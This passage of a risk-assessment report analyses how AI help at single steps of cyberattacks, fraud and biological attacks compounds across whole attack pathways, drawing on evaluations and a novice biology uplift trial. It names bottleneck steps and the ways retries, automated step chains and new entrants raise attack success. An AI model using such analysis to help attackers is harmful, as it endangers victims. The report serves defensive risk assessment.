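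That next position is shaky because it depends heavily on one attack. Without SolarWinds, which the team treats as an outlier, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11.0%. The sample also contains only famous attacks that did great damage or could have, so we can learn little from it about ordinary crime. The team did ask the specialists for the least that a sophisticated adversary might need at each phase, but the published averages describe only the median expert. A criminal who rents ready-made tools may spend almost nothing on weaponization, while a beginner may be unable to do it at all.

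Pattern Labs, an outside company, supplied 50 unpublished challenges for the tests. In each one the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, using at most 30 commands. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: both of the trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Google has long since replaced this experimental model, so its scores are not a sound basis for judging current systems, but the method is much less dated.

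Ranking the phases of an attack by cost helps in interpreting test results. The model did best on challenges in avoiding detection, solving 40% of them. Rodriguez and colleagues place that skill mainly in installation and in command and control, the two cheapest phases in the survey, so on cost alone the model's best score matters least. Making both phases free would save less than 10% of the average attack's cost. The model solved 30% of the challenges in malware development, which belongs largely to the expensive weaponization phase, and about 6% of those in exploiting flaws.

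Cost may be the wrong measure for avoiding detection, however. An attacker who is noticed usually has to start again or give up, so stealth affects his chance of success more than it affects his budget. The phases might have ranked quite differently if the survey had also covered how often a median expert would fail at each one.

### Dampeners

The seven phases end when the attacker has acted inside the victim's systems. The Golden Gate Institute calls Google DeepMind's work far more comprehensive than its own, but notes that DeepMind's omits softer skills such as money laundering, and the balance between attack and defence. Such a ranking would not include the bottleneck of a crew that can't move its money.

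The institute starts its own analysis by asking why criminals would carry out, say, 1,000 attacks of some kind each week rather than 2,000. Something must hold the number down, and the institute calls anything that does so a dampener. A dampener can be a rate-limiting step, as when attackers run out of companies vulnerable to ransomware, or a thermostatic effect, such as government retaliation.

This puzzle explains why the institute's criterion for a significant rise in attacks requires AI to help with every rate-limiting step. One remaining steep step is enough to keep the rate of attacks from rising. But steepness varies, and if a step gets harder only gradually, attackers may do somewhat more of it when everything else becomes easier.

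Retaliation can bind when no step does. Take the fraud crew after AI has relieved messages, conversations and payments, so that it could complete 300 frauds a week at $2,000 each. Suppose that police attention grows with the crew's activity, and that n frauds a week cost it 10 × n² dollars on average in arrests, seized money and closed accounts (an invented formula). Its weekly profit is

profit = 2,000n − 10n²

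which is highest at n = 100. Beyond that, each extra fraud costs more than it brings in, so the crew stops at 100 although it could do 300. No step explains the limit, and raising the crew's capacity to 3,000 would change nothing. The original crew, with its 60 payments a week, would never notice the police limit, because its payment step stops it first. The limit isn't fixed either. If AI helped the crew find richer victims, so that each fraud brought in $5,000, the best number would rise to 250.

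The ranking procedure therefore needs a final question about who would react, and at what volume of attacks, if the attacker could do every step as often as he liked. The institute answers it separately for each type of attack. For targeted phishing, it expects detection and prosecution to tighten only if the problem gets much worse, while potential victims may grow harder to fool as news of AI-written messages spreads. One crew's frauds also make victims and banks warier of every other crew, so a crew can face a reaction without having changed its own behaviour.

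Its tables list the steps of targeted phishing and mark which are bottlenecks. Identifying targets, persuading them, moving between machines inside a network, gaining wider access rights, and finding and extracting valuable data all are. Setting up infrastructure, the first break-in and remote control of the compromised machine are not, and turning the result into money is a bottleneck only in some cases. The institute also estimates what level of AI would automate each step. It thinks models of roughly GPT-4's ability can write a convincing message, while moving through a network would need agents with specialised training, or even AI that matches a typical human expert across most tasks.

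By the criterion, scams aimed at large numbers of individuals should grow first, because they never require the attacker to move through a network. Intrusions that spread across many machines should grow later. Scams aimed at a few valuable individuals may not grow at all, even if AI agents remove their bottlenecks, because the supply of suitable victims is limited and better AI does not create more. The institute similarly expects little growth in denial-of-service attacks that flood a network with generic traffic, because they depend on a supply of easily hijacked machines and of profitable, unprotected targets. It expects more growth in attacks that imitate real users, which attackers have to tailor to each website.

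These are analysts' judgements, not measurements, and the institute had published analyses of only two of the five types of attack it planned to cover. Agents of the kind it describes are now on sale, so some of its forecasts can be checked against records of attacks.

### Weak attackers and strong ones

Dampeners apply to a whole category of attackers, but the steps limit each attacker differently. Sandberg and Nelson modeled these differences to ask whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or the few with many. They describe each attacker by a single quantity, power. An attack has N independent steps, and an attacker's chance of passing each one rises with power along an S-curve. The chance is close to zero for weak attackers, climbs steeply in the middle, and levels off near certainty for strong ones. Power follows a power law, so each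 time it rises by a given factor, the number of attackers falls by a constant factor. If ten times the power means a thousandth as many attackers, then for every 10,000 weak attackers there are only ten that are ten times as powerful.

The number of successful attacks to expect from a group is then

successes = number of attackers × (chance per step)^N

Let the 10,000 weak attackers pass each step 10% of the time and the ten strong ones 90% of the time. These are invented figures, with two groups standing in for Sandberg and Nelson's continuous range. If everyone makes one attempt, the expected successes are:

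| Steps | Weak attackers | Strong attackers | Weak attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 4.8 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |

When an attack requires many steps, nearly every success comes from high-powered attackers, although lower-powered ones outnumber them a thousand to one. Sandberg and Nelson also find in their model that the expected perpetrator is high-powered, but that lower-powered attackers can soon become the likelier source as the number of necessary steps falls.

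Qureshi and colleagues rely on that second effect in their argument about ESM3, the protein-design model, which they think could make four of seven steps easier. If everyone were certain to succeed at those four, the pathway would behave like the three-step row of the table, and the weak attackers' expected successes would rise from 0.001 to 10. But if AI only doubled the weak attackers' chance at each of the four, from 10% to 20%, their expected successes would rise sixteenfold, to 0.016, and the strong attackers would still account for well over 99% of the total. How far ESM3 shifts the risk towards weak attackers therefore depends on both how many steps it affects and how much easier it makes them.

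The S-curve also affects what a test finds. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of passing a step by seven, the odds being the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. (Adding a fixed amount of power has this effect on the logistic curve, a common choice of S-curve.) Someone who passed 1% of the time now passes 6.6% of the time. Someone at 50% goes to 87.5%, and someone at 95% goes to just over 99%. A trial that recruits people from the middle will find a rise of 37.5 percentage points, while one that recruits experts will find a rise of only about four. The weakest people gain less than six points, but their chance of passing rises by the largest factor. When the steps' chances multiply, their chance of completing the whole attack rises by that same factor.

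Montague bases his objection on Sandberg and Nelson's other result, that the hardest of several unequal steps is the main limit. He describes one step late in the pathway as tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than those before it. He says that step is limited by the need to collect real-world data, which neither better biotechnology nor AI makes much easier. Even if AI removed all the earlier steps, weak attackers would stop at that one.

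The figures above show how strong this effect can be. Suppose AI makes every other step certain to succeed, while weak attackers pass the hard step once in ten million attempts and strong attackers pass it once in ten. The 10,000 weak attackers can then expect 0.001 successes in total, and the ten strong attackers can expect 1. Almost all the risk still comes from the strong attackers, even though AI has removed the difficulty from every step but one.

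Montague presents this as overturning Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion, which he summarises as saying that disgruntled students and amateurs together make up most of the danger. But their abstract starts from the opposite position, that powerful actors are the more likely perpetrators until the number of steps falls. So the two papers agree about pathways that stay long or contain one very hard step. They disagree about whether new technology is really shortening the pathway, which depends on whether Montague's hard step is as hard, and as resistant to AI, as he believes. He sets known agents aside as less dangerous, because defenders already understand them.

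Different assumptions about the likely attacker lead to opposite policies. Montague thinks small groups and individuals lack the resources and that states mostly avoid such weapons, which leaves mid-sized organisations with a strong ideology. He would therefore put less effort into controlling access to laboratory tools and more into intelligence work that could spot a large development programme. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to the many people and groups who might want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and AI could help make it so. The post favours measures that keep weakly resourced attackers out, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and better safeguards on AI systems. An assessor who accepts the post's view should watch the steps that stop weak attackers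 today, while one who accepts Montague's should check whether each new tool makes the hard step easier.

Montague also says that others overlooked his step because, until recently, the earlier steps were so hard that few people thought about the difficulties after them. This is a general problem for the ranking procedure, because few attackers have reached the later steps of a difficult pathway. There are therefore few records of how hard those steps are, and the attackers who did reach them were not typical.

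### The selection error

Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experts each try to rob an online bank account, which takes two steps: breaking in and getting the money out. Novices pass each step 1% of the time and experts 90% of the time. Without AI, an average of 10 novices and 9 experts break in. Of those 19, an average of 8.2 get the money out, nearly all of them experts. An investigator who studies every break-in on record will find that about 43% ended in theft.

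Now AI raises the novices' chance of breaking in from 1% to 90% but doesn't help them get the money out. The investigator expects 909 break-ins, applies her 43%, and predicts about 392 thefts. Her prediction is too high because the additional break-ins are all by novices.

| | Novices | Experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Break in without AI | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Get the money out without AI | 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
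| Break in with AI | 900 | 9 | 909 |
| Get the money out with AI | 9 | 8.1 | 17.1 |

The true figure is about 17. Thefts double, but the investigator expected a 48-fold rise. Her 43% was correct for the people she had studied, but she applied it to people who could not have got that far before. A larger sample of the same records would not have revealed the error.

The 43% is an average of the two groups' chances, weighted by how many from each group get through the first step:

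pooled rate = (10 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.9) / (10 + 9) = 0.43

With AI, the weights change from 10 and 9 to 900 and 9, and the pooled rate falls to 1.9%, although neither group has got worse. If AI mainly helped experts break in, the old rate would instead be too low, because the people reaching the later step would be more skilled than before.

The mistake also distorts the ranking. In the pooled records, getting the money out looks like a modest obstacle, because perfect help could raise the success rate by a factor of about 2.3 at most. Novices succeed at this step only 1% of the time, so perfect help could raise their rate a hundredfold, and the step becomes their bottleneck as soon as AI gets them in. The investigator would therefore stop worrying about the step that now holds back 900 people.

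The remedy is to estimate each step separately for each kind of attacker, multiply within each group, and then add the groups together. This gives 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 9 for the novices and 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 for the experts. (The 1,000 is an assumption, since an easier first step may attract more people.) The novices' 1% can contain the same error on a smaller scale. The ten novices who broke in without help were probably more able than the other 990, so their success rate at the second step would overstate everyone else's. In a safer test, researchers would recruit ordinary novices, give them a finished break-in in a simulated bank and see how many could get any further.

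Pooling causes a different error in a calculation that Walsh published. He used data from an OpenAI trial in which 100 people planned a biological attack on paper, half with only the internet and half with a chatbot as well. The trial had five tasks, roughly one for each step of an attack, and biosecurity experts scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Walsh treated the scores as proxies for the chance of success. For each group, he drew a score for each step from all the members' scores, multiplied the five together, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average chance of success was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it.

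Because the simulation draws each step's score from the whole group, a simulated attacker can have the best participant's score at one step and the worst participant's at the next. If people who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, the real averages would be higher than both of Walsh's figures, because the most able participants would be strong at every step. The ratio between the two averages could be higher or lower. Multiplying each participant's own five scores would avoid the problem, and would also show whether the chatbot's apparent benefit came from many people doing slightly better or from a few who could already do most of the tasks. The scores would still measure written plans, and Walsh warns that planning and carrying out a plan are distinct abilities.

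## Checking whether relief at one step multiplies gains elsewhere

The ranking procedure removes the step that AI relieves and keeps every other step equally hard. The gain it gives is an upper limit only if those other steps stay the same, and sometimes they don't. An attacker may put the saved effort into other steps, let AI run several neighbouring steps without supervision, or repeat failed attempts more often. Better prospects may also lead other people to try. Any of these can produce a compounding gain, which is an overall gain larger than the relieved step's own improvement accounts for. Each depends on different conditions, so an assessor has to check them separately.

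### Freed effort

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather at launch made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used it as an example of production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. He defined a worker's quality at a task as the share of the product's maximum value that can be expected to survive his work, and multiplied the qualities together:

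value = q1 × q2 × … × qn × (value if every task goes perfectly)

This is the product rule again, except that a task can also go partly wrong, as when a slightly flawed garment sells at half price.

In Kremer's model, doing one task better makes it more worthwhile to do the others better. Suppose a two-step fraud has a quality of 0.5 at each step. Raising the second step to 0.6 adds 0.05 to the product of the two. If AI has already raised the first step to 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.09, so the attacker has more reason to work on the step that AI hasn't improved. But the improvement multiplies the whole by 1.2 in both cases, so the gains don't yet compound. The factor would be larger only if the second step itself improved more.

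Relief at one step can improve the others by freeing up time. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for each remaining task and does it better. They call this the focus mechanism.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. An attacker works alone on three steps, and the quality of each step equals the share of his time he spends on it. He does best by giving each step a third of his time, so the attack has an overall quality of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. Then AI takes over the first step, and he gives half his time to each of the other two.

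| Who does the first step | Quality of the three steps | Whole | Gain in the whole | Gain at the first step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/27 | none | none |
| AI, half as well as he did | 1/6, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/24 | 1.1-fold | 0.5-fold |
| AI, exactly as well | 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/12 | 2.25-fold | none |
| AI, at 0.9 | 0.9, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.225 | 6.1-fold | 2.7-fold |

The whole attack improves in both the second and third rows, but an assessor who compared AI with the attacker on the first step alone would report a loss in the second and no uplift in the third. The attacker is better off handing the step to AI as long as AI's quality on it is above 4/27, or about 0.15.

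Freed time alone gives a factor of 2.25 here. If n steps share his time equally, the factor is (n / (n − 1))^(n − 1), which is 2 for two steps, 2.37 for four, and never more than about 2.72. It can be far larger if the relieved step used to take most of his time. If two other steps each got 10% of his time before and now get 50%, the whole improves 25-fold, not counting any change at the relieved step.

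All this depends on the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the 2.25 would shrink to 1.5, and if extra time made no difference, it would be 1. Conversations with a victim probably go better when a fraudster has longer to prepare, but the newcomer who knows nobody willing to move a second payment is unlikely to find someone by thinking harder. The person whose time AI frees must also be able to do the other work. In the Myanmar scam operation, AI could free the many staff who only befriend victims, but their managers might not trust them with laundering money.

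When steps happen in sequence, it also matters where the effort goes. In a second version of his model, Kremer lets workers discard a product that has already gone wrong. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands if the rest was acceptable. Late mistakes waste more work, so the most skilled people work on the late stages. An attacking group that followed this logic would move its best people towards the end of the pathway once AI could handle the beginning, and the gain might then appear several steps away from where AI was used.

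So the sign to look for is an improvement at steps where nobody used AI. A trial that allots each task its own fixed time can't reveal it, because participants can't carry saved time over to other tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans suggests a similar check for ordinary jobs, in which researchers record how long people spend on each task before and after they adopt AI, along with the quality of the tasks that remain. He also warns that the saved time may not go into those remaining tasks, leaving less work for fewer people. An attacker could likewise leave the saved time unused.

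### Unbroken runs of automated steps

Demirer and colleagues assume that a person has to check whatever AI produces. If AI does a single step, someone checks that step. If it does several steps in a row, someone checks only the last one, and the steps before it cost no human time. An unbroken run of this kind, which the paper calls an AI chain, has an expected cost of

cost = time to check the last step / (q1 × q2 × … × qr)

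where each q is the chance that AI gets one step right. The division is there because AI has to repeat the entire run until it gets every step right, and somebody checks the result each time.

One of the paper's examples has three steps. The times are in arbitrary units.

| Step | Time for a person | Time to check AI's attempt | Chance AI succeeds | Expected time with AI alone on this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
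| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is assessed separately, AI is worth using only on the third, which lowers the total from 39 to 35.4, a saving of about 9%. If AI does all three steps in one run, it succeeds 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 26% of the time, so it needs about 3.9 tries. A person spends 4 units checking each try, which brings the total to 15.6, a saving of 60%. The full run saves more even though AI is bad at the second step, because handing that step back to a person would break the run and bring back the labor-intensive first step as well.

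The order of the steps can matter as much as AI's ability at each. Demirer and colleagues take two steps that AI does fairly well (a person needs 8 units, checking takes 6, and AI succeeds 70% of the time) and two that it does badly (6, 3.5 and 30%). If the good and bad steps alternate, using AI never saves work and the total is 28 units. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both before a single check, which takes an expected 6 / 0.49 = 12.2 units instead of 16 and reduces the total to 24.2. Testing the four steps separately would show no benefit from AI at any of them, in either order.

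Runs also make gains sudden. In another of the paper's examples, two steps become easier for AI as a single measure of its quality rises towards 1. Below 0.5, a person does both steps. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does only the easier one. Above that, AI does both in a run. Raising AI quality from 0.81 to 0.90 cuts the total time from 10.9 to 10.4, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the time from 10.4 to 4.5. An assessor who extrapolated from the first improvement would expect the second to save only about a tenth of the time it actually does.

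*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a similar jump with a different cause. People often learn things from one task that help with the next, so they keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster therefore has little or no effect on output, while automating the rest has a larger effect. For example, a fraudster who researches a victim himself knows what to say when she replies. AI that does only the research may save him no time, because he still has to read it all, but AI that also holds the conversation lets him drop both tasks.

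For attackers, runs affect skill requirements and hand-offs as well as time. In the part of their model where firms can redraw jobs, Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker in charge of a run needs only the skill to check its last step. Under that assumption, someone who could never do the middle steps could manage the whole sequence if he could recognise success at the end. Firms also save time on hand-offs, in which one worker explains to the next what he has done. In a criminal group, each hand-off also involves another person who might cheat or talk to the police, so removing one may be worth more to the group than to a company.

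The conditions are fairly demanding. AI must handle consecutive steps, each reliably enough that the whole run succeeds reasonably often. Someone must be able to tell at the end whether the run worked. A failed run must also do the attacker little harm, because the formula includes only the work of checking it. If a mistake in the middle of an intrusion alerts the victim, the third row of the model's figures no longer applies, and the attacker may prefer to supervise every step.

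Evidence from legitimate work suggests that the mechanism exists, but that runs of consecutive AI-executed tasks have been short. Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of job tasks with records of what people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. Runs averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random. AI did about 13% of the tasks overall, and a task was four to six percentage points more likely to go to AI if the task next to it did, after the researchers allowed for differences between types of occupation or activity. The database doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model supply it. They got a similar result for run length with business processes whose order practitioners had written down.

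The claim that scattered steps hold back AI use has weaker support. The pattern appears in the business processes but not clearly in the job database, and the paper reports only associations. The usage records come from 2025, and AI agents have become much better at working unsupervised since then, so the average of 1.45 is a poor guide to how long a run can be now.

An assessor can look for this mechanism by testing neighbouring steps together. If AI completes a pair about as often as expected from its scores on the separate steps, and a person needs to check only the end, the pair belongs in the ranking as a single step with its own cost. The assessor can also count how often people step in. If that number falls faster than AI's score on any one step rises, AI is probably completing several steps in a row without help.

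### Cheap retries

Kremer's model rules out one way of making up for poor quality. Within a single production process, he assumes, a firm can't substitute quantity for quality, so two mediocre chefs don't equal one good one. That is often true of people. It is less true of software that can try again at almost no cost, as long as somebody can recognise a success. If each attempt works with chance p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of r attempts works is

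1 − (1 − p)^r

At p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts and 87% in 200. So if AI cuts the cost of an attempt to a twentieth without changing p, an attacker who could afford ten attempts can now afford 200, and is about nine times as likely to get through the step. A test that measured success per attempt would show no uplift.

Retries help more when the attacker can repeat a failed step without starting over. Take three steps that each work 20% of the time. One pass through all three succeeds 0.8% of the time, and five full passes raise that to 3.9%. With up to five tries at each step, the attacker passes each step 67% of the time and all three 30% of the time, nearly 38 times as often as in a single pass. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, gives the general formula, [1 − (1 − p)^r]^k for k steps with up to r tries each and a success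 rate of p per try. It also points out that retries don't make a very long sequence likely to succeed. With the same five tries at each of 20 steps, the attacker succeeds only about 0.04% of the time.

The condition about independence does a lot of work. Suppose that half of all targets are immune to what the attacker is doing, and that each attempt on the others works 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but against an unknown target the attacker's chance can never exceed 50%. Or suppose that attempts are independent but each failure carries a 5% risk of exposure, after which he has to stop. His chance then can't exceed

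p / (p + (1 − p) × 0.05) = 17%

however cheap the attempts become.

| Attempts | Independent | Half the targets immune | 5% risk of exposure after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 17% |

The three cases have similar success rates at ten attempts per target but very different ones at 200, so an assessor who tested only ten could not tell which case she had.

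Failures with a common cause have the opposite effect on a sequence of different steps. *Grounded Scaling* shows that if a session tends to go well or badly as a whole, the chance of passing every step can be higher than the product of the separate chances, because a good session gets the attacker through many steps. A mix of skilled and unskilled attackers has the same effect.

Whether an attacker can retry depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stateful environments, where he gets one attempt, and non-stateful ones, where he gets as many as he can pay for. A login page that locks the account after several failures is stateful, because each failure changes what he faces next. A copy of a program on his own computer is non-stateful, because he can restore it and start again. He can sometimes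 get around the one-attempt limit by building a copy of the target and practising on it before making his real attempt. AI might make this possible for more targets if it makes good copies easier to build.

They also measured the effect of retries by giving an AI agent three sets of security puzzles, of the same hidden-flag kind that Google DeepMind used, and letting it make between one and ten attempts at each. Success rose markedly on all three sets, but each further attempt added less than the one before, plausibly because the first few attempts solve the puzzles within the agent's reach and later ones mostly repeat failures on the rest. In a separate comparison, they limited computing to eight hours on one high-end processor and tested several ways an attacker could improve the agent by himself, from repeated attempts to further training. On a set of 36 puzzles from a competition for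 high-school students, success could rise by more than 40% relative to the starting point. The agent ran on a 2024 open model that is now far behind the best, so its scores are out of date, but the finding that attackers can do better than a one-shot test suggests still holds.

Evaluations of AI models have allowed different numbers of attempts, which makes their results hard to compare. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's evaluation of its o3 and o4-mini models counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30 attempts, and a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 by British and American government institutes allowed ten. A model that solves a puzzle on 1% of attempts would have an 11% chance of passing with 12 attempts, 26% with 30 and 9.6% with ten.

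*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers how repeated attempts affect defenders. An attacker has to get past all the defences in one campaign, but he can usually run campaigns until one works, and a failure does him little harm unless it alerts the defenders or reveals his techniques. If AI lets attackers make more attempts in the same time, defenders must stop a larger share to keep the number of intrusions constant. For example, a defender who stops 99% of attempts would have to stop 99.95% if attempts increased 20-fold. The paper also gives cases where eventually getting in once isn't enough. An attacker who needs to get in before a crisis ends may run out of time, and one who wants to stay inside a network may have to break in again every time the defenders remove him.

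An assessor should check whether the success rate was still climbing at the last attempt the test allowed. If it was, the reported score is a lower bound on what a patient attacker could do. She should also record how much money, time and material each attempt took, whether the attacker could tell that an attempt had worked, and what a failure would have changed at a real target. A step that uses up scarce material or weeks of work allows few retries however much AI helps with planning, unless planning was what used up most of the material or time.

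### New attackers

The first three mechanisms make an existing attacker more successful. Relief can also increase the number of attackers, because some people who would like to commit a fraud don't try when it is likely to fail. Once AI improves their chances, more of them try.

Suppose that 100 people each attempt a fraud that works 1% of the time, so that one succeeds on average. AI triples the chance to 3%. If the number of attackers stays at 100, three succeed. If the number also triples, because it rises in proportion to the chance of success, nine do. In general, if the chance rises by a factor g, and the number of attackers rises by g^e, then

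gain in successful attacks = g^(1 + e)

The exponent e measures how strongly people respond to better prospects. At e = 0 nobody new arrives and the gain is g. At e = 0.5 the threefold improvement gives 5.2 times as many successes. Newcomers will usually be less able than existing attackers. If the 200 new attackers succeed only 1.5% of the time, there are six successes instead of nine, and the overall success rate is 2%, compared with 3% for the experienced attackers.

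Entry also multiplies the other compounding gains, because people respond to their overall prospects, whatever the reason for them. The lone attacker whose AI was exactly as good as he was at one step gained 2.25-fold from freed time. If others in his position noticed, and e were 1, successful attacks would rise about fivefold, even though a test of that step would have shown no uplift.

New crews can raise the total number of frauds even when the same bottleneck limits each crew. The fraud crew with AI-written messages still completes only 60 frauds a week because it can't move more payments. Ten such crews would complete 600 if each had its own way of moving money, but far fewer if they shared one pool of money mules. So the assessor has to check whether new crews bring their own capacity at the next hard step or share what already exists.

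This question is much harder to answer for biological attacks, because very few people have ever attempted one and nobody can estimate e from so few cases. Righetti's report has to assume how many people would try, which depends on motive at least as much as on technical prospects.

Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, provides a test from before modern AI. Collecting the money was the step that became easier. Victims of an early example, spread on floppy disks in 1989, were told to mail their payment to a post office box in Panama. Later gangs used prepaid vouchers, which suited small sums. Cryptocurrency then let victims in any country send large payments that no bank could reverse, so extortionists, unlike password thieves, did not have to depend on money mules. CryptoLocker, which began spreading in 2013, asked for Bitcoin, and Wei and colleagues cite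 an estimate that victims now pay ransomware attackers over a billion dollars a year.

The order of events suggests that payment had been a bottleneck. Criminals knew how to encrypt other people's files well before 2013, but ransomware became a large business only afterwards. Cryptocurrency was not enough by itself. Bitcoin had existed since 2009, and CryptoLocker also accepted vouchers. Other things changed in the following years. Developers rented out their ransomware for a share of the ransoms, so someone who could break into a network no longer had to write the software. Gangs began stealing files as well as locking them, and threatened to publish what they stole. Businesses came to depend more heavily on their networks, and some gangs operated from countries that seldom prosecuted them.

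Renting ransomware is one way for new attackers to enter, and easier payment may have encouraged it by giving partners a simple way to split the proceeds. But the growth in total payments can't show how much of the increase came from new attackers, because payments would also have risen if the same gangs had demanded more from each victim. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to count the active groups before and after the change, note how many were new, and compare ransomware with a kind of cybercrime where cryptocurrency did not make payment easier. The timing alone makes it plausible that easier payment drew in new attackers, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect was.

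Entry by new attackers produces evidence that the other mechanisms don't. Police arrest more first-time offenders, more sellers offer ready-made tools, and attempts may rise while the average success rate falls. An assessor who saw only the falling success rate might conclude that the threat was shrinking. A trial can't measure entry, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

### When none of these gains appears

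Making one step easier brings no gains beyond that step's own improvement when four conditions all hold. First, the time AI saves can't improve the other steps, either because specialists do each one or because those steps depend on something other than effort. Second, the steps on either side still need a person, so AI can't do several steps in a row. Third, failures are expensive, expose the attacker or share a cause, so more attempts add little. Fourth, better prospects don't change how many people try.

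A well-funded group that wants to steal from one particular bank might meet all four conditions. The person who writes its messages has no other task. An insider chose the recipient, and a colleague of the writer will take over by telephone as soon as she replies. The bank will tighten its controls after one failed attempt, and only a few groups have the money and contacts to try something similar. For this group, AI that doubles the chance of a reply only doubles the chance of success, as the product rule predicts. If a later AI system could also hold the telephone conversation, the second condition would fail, although the test of messages would give the same result.

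## Comparing per-step results with tests of the whole pathway

If researchers test the same people or AI systems on both the individual steps and the whole pathway, they can measure whether a gain at one step shrinks, carries over or compounds. Few studies do both. The most useful ones cover laboratory work by novices, simulated network attacks by AI agents, and ordinary software development, where researchers can count the finished products.

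### When almost nobody finishes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

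The five tasks together model the laboratory part of making a virus. Three of them form the trial's core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Each participant accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of a group's rate, so one more success in the AI group would have made the groups about equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly lowering or greatly raising the success rate.

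The single tasks look different. The counts below follow from the ratios and differences that the trial published.

| Task | Succeeded without AI (of 76) | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 | 63 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 | 53 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Producing a laboratory virus (core) | 9 | 14 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 |
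| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 |

People using AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. One fewer person finished with AI than without it, whereas multiplying the ratios for the three core tasks would predict 62% more.

Multiplying these success rates fails because the product rule needs conditional probabilities, and these rates are shares of everyone who started. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so everyone who produced the virus had also grown cells. People who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at others. Without AI, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. If those successes had been unrelated, one or two people would have managed both, but five did. With AI, 12 people assembled the DNA and 14 produced the virus. About two would have been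 expected to manage both, and four did. So more people produced the virus with AI, but slightly fewer of them also assembled the DNA. This would happen if AI had helped weaker participants with one task but not the other, though with numbers this small, chance explains it just as well.

There is also weak evidence that the bottleneck moved. In the core sequence, the step that the fewest participants completed was producing the virus for those without AI and assembling DNA for those with it. The trial's records show that the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, which may explain this. Participants with AI made their first request for materials sooner, but they made the correct request at about the same rate as those without it. Only 12 participants with AI completed the DNA task, so perfect help with the other two tasks could not have raised completion of the whole sequence above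 about 16%.

The time saved did not clearly help either. Participants could work on several tasks at once, so the trial could have detected a benefit from freed effort. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier but did no better at assembling DNA. They may have spent the extra days on other things, or more time may not have helped without correct information.

The trial could have missed small gains that multiplied across steps. Suppose AI raised the chance of passing each core task by a quarter, about the gain the trial found for growing cells, and the three gains multiplied. Completion would nearly double, from five people to about ten. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it would have missed an effect of this size nearly two times in three. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 300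 people in each group. The trial had so little statistical power because the tasks turned out much harder than expected. Its designers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

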